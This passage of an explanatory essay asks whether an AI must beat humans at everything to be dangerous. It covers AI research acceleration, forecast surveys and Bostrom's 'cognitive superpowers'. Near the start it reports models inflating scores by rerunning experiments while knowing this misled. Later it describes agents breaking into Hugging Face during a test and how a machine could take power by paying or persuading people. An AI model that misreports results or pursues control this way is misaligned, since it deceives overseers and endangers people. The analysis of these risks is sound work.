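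Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. Two newer models had probably read the paper during training but still could not fully match its result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

The comparison was hard, though, because the models were competing with a success picked from many human attempts. Researchers publish the methods that work, and a typical human researcher with the same computing budget would probably have failed too. Epoch tried only one problem, and Owen and Bye emphasise that recent models do far better than those of a year ago would have.

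AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing over the next year.

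The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills involved are getting harder to measure.

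AI is helping to improve AI, as the first premise requires. But METR measured the improvement mostly on "well-specified tasks" with clear answers, where AI was already strong. We can't conclude from its finding whether AI is also improving twice as fast in its weak domains.

### Why forecasts differ by decades

Forecasts of when AI will be better than people at everything depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the dates by which their combined forecasts gave each a 50% chance, along with the results of a similar survey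 in 2022.

| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Machines should therefore be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task, but the researchers put the occupation milestone 69 years after the task milestone. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves. Before answering, those asked about occupations considered particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and tried to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. That may have reminded them of difficulties that people don't think of when asked about "every task".

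Neither date is a forecast of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Both questions include physical work, which his definition leaves out. Both also allow a different machine for each job, so a collection of specialized machines could satisfy them. However, Grace and colleagues told the researchers to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. This is the same exception needed for championship chess and a brother's apology.

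In a single year, the researchers' forecast date for every task moved 13 years earlier, and their date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. They answered before almost all of the progress described above, so even the 2023 forecasts are probably out of date.

Published scenarios of the future have more precise milestones. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues released in April 2025, has several, and the table compares three of them with OpenAI's.

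| Milestone | Domains | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern (OpenAI) | Well-defined research tasks | Can carry them out under human direction |
| Superhuman coder (*AI 2027*) | Coding for AI research | As good as the best engineer, but faster and cheaper |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (*AI 2027*) | AI research | Vastly better than the best researcher |
| Superintelligence (*AI 2027*) | Every cognitive task | Much better than the best human |

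In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. The first three milestones in the table concern a single domain, while the last, superintelligence, covers all cognitive domains. Kokotajlo and colleagues can put the last so soon after the others only because they accept something like the argument that AI research can produce every other skill. Someone who thinks AI will get feedback slowly in nurseries and hospitals could accept their dates for the coder and the researcher but put superintelligence ten years later.

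The same group has since defined "much better" more exactly. The machine's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the best nursery teacher scores 100 and the median one 70, the machine has to score 160. But because the definition again says "virtually all", the machine could presumably miss that score in nursery teaching and still qualify.

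Past forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and found that the public and superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, about a third of what they achieved.

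This record is a good reason to expect progress in mathematics and coding to come sooner than forecast. It is weaker evidence about the domains where AI is behind, because forecasters usually predict things that will be measured, such as benchmark scores and revenue. Nobody seems to have forecast how well AI would run a nursery class in 2026, for example, so we can't say whether such a forecast would have been too cautious.

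### Whether power requires being better at everything

A machine that never caught up in some domains could still be extremely powerful if it was ahead in the ones that matter most for power. Bostrom's 2014 book lists six "cognitive superpowers" that a machine could use to gain control.

| Superpower | What a machine could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
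| Strategising | Achieve distant goals against clever opponents |
| Social manipulation | Persuade people to help it |
| Hacking | Break into computer systems |
| Technology research | Invent weapons and other tools |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to pay for the rest |

Bostrom's list of six powers leaves out most of what people do, such as looking after small children. He thought that a full superintelligence would have all six, and that a machine with the first, intelligence amplification, could use it to acquire the others. He was unsure whether a machine could have only some of them for long, because each seemed to need something close to general intelligence. But he could imagine a specialised engineering system that was far better than humans at technology research but had no other skills.

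So far, AI's progress on Bostrom's list has been uneven. AI is more persuasive in writing than champion debaters, and about level with the best people at forecasting, which strategists rely on. It has already done some damage by hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the better models Epoch tested in the autumn still couldn't plan an experiment to its satisfaction.

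Yampolskiy claims that AI needs superiority in only "a few strategic domains" to be dangerous. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021), a doctor and US Air Force colonel, uses "savant" for any software that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, even a pocket calculator. He argues that savants are a more urgent danger than superintelligence because they already exist and people can use them. Software that excels only at biology should also come before a superintelligence, which has to excel at biology and nearly everything else.

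Sotos also points out that a person and a savant working together have no weak domains by human standards, even though the savant alone does. The person does whatever the savant can't, so the pair is at least as good at everything as a person working alone, and far better at some things. The pair would pursue the person's goals, which is dangerous if the person wants to start an epidemic.

He supports his case with a calculation. If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the chance that civilisation survives falls to one half after 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that is no more dangerous than any one of them shortens this period by only 28 days.

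That conclusion assumes that the machine is about as dangerous as one person. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5 per cent chance per year of ending civilisation, which would cut the 231 years in the same example to about 13. He answers that a world with tens of thousands of dangerous people is nearer and more likely than murderous software. This may be a reason to worry about savants first, but it doesn't make the superintelligence unimportant. The calculation supports Yampolskiy, because the machine's danger depends on what it can destroy, not on how many other things it does well.

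One counterargument is that a machine's weak domains would give people a check on it. In Barak and Edelman's example, a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers keeps control partly because AI's advantage in long-term planning is small. Similarly, a machine that couldn't repair a power station would depend on people who can, and they could refuse. Such a check works only if the machine needs the skill for whatever it is trying to do and can't work around its weakness, and if the people who have the skill are willing and able to withhold it.

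Whether a superintelligence needs the skills it lacks depends on what kind of power it wants. Destroying things requires relatively few skills. The machine Conitzer imagines, for example, could kill everyone without being able to keep itself running for long. Governing a country for decades would require far more, including keeping the electricity on and settling disputes among people who dislike being governed by a machine. Weak domains therefore protect better against lasting rule by machines than against catastrophe, unless the machine cares about its own survival and can see that it would not last long without people.

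A machine may also find a way around a weakness. If it couldn't repair a power station, it could pay or persuade a crew to do it, and the crew might not know whom they were working for. Human dictators can't repair power stations either, but they stay in power because enough people with the necessary skills obey them, out of fear, for money or because they see no alternative. A machine that was better than humans at persuasion and earning money might get the same obedience, although a country's engineers would find it easier to act together against it if they knew about it early.

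People can't rely on a machine's weakness until somebody finds it, so an undiscovered weakness makes the machine no safer. KataGo was beating every professional at Go long before anyone discovered that it misjudged rings of stones, and nobody found that out by watching it play normally.

Sotos suggests limiting the dangerous tools within a machine's reach, such as weapons and laboratories that can make harmful microbes. This check doesn't depend on any weakness in the machine's thinking, because even a brilliant plan takes time if it requires equipment that nobody has built yet. The same limits would hinder people who use savants. But the limits would have to keep up with technology, and AI is getting better at technology research.

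The protection from weak domains may not last long either, because companies often have the strongest reasons to remove the weaknesses that protect us most. A robot that could maintain a power station and an agent that could run a business for years without supervision would both be worth a great deal of money. AI might remain worse than a good teacher at calming a three-year-old for much longer, but it would rarely need that skill to take power.
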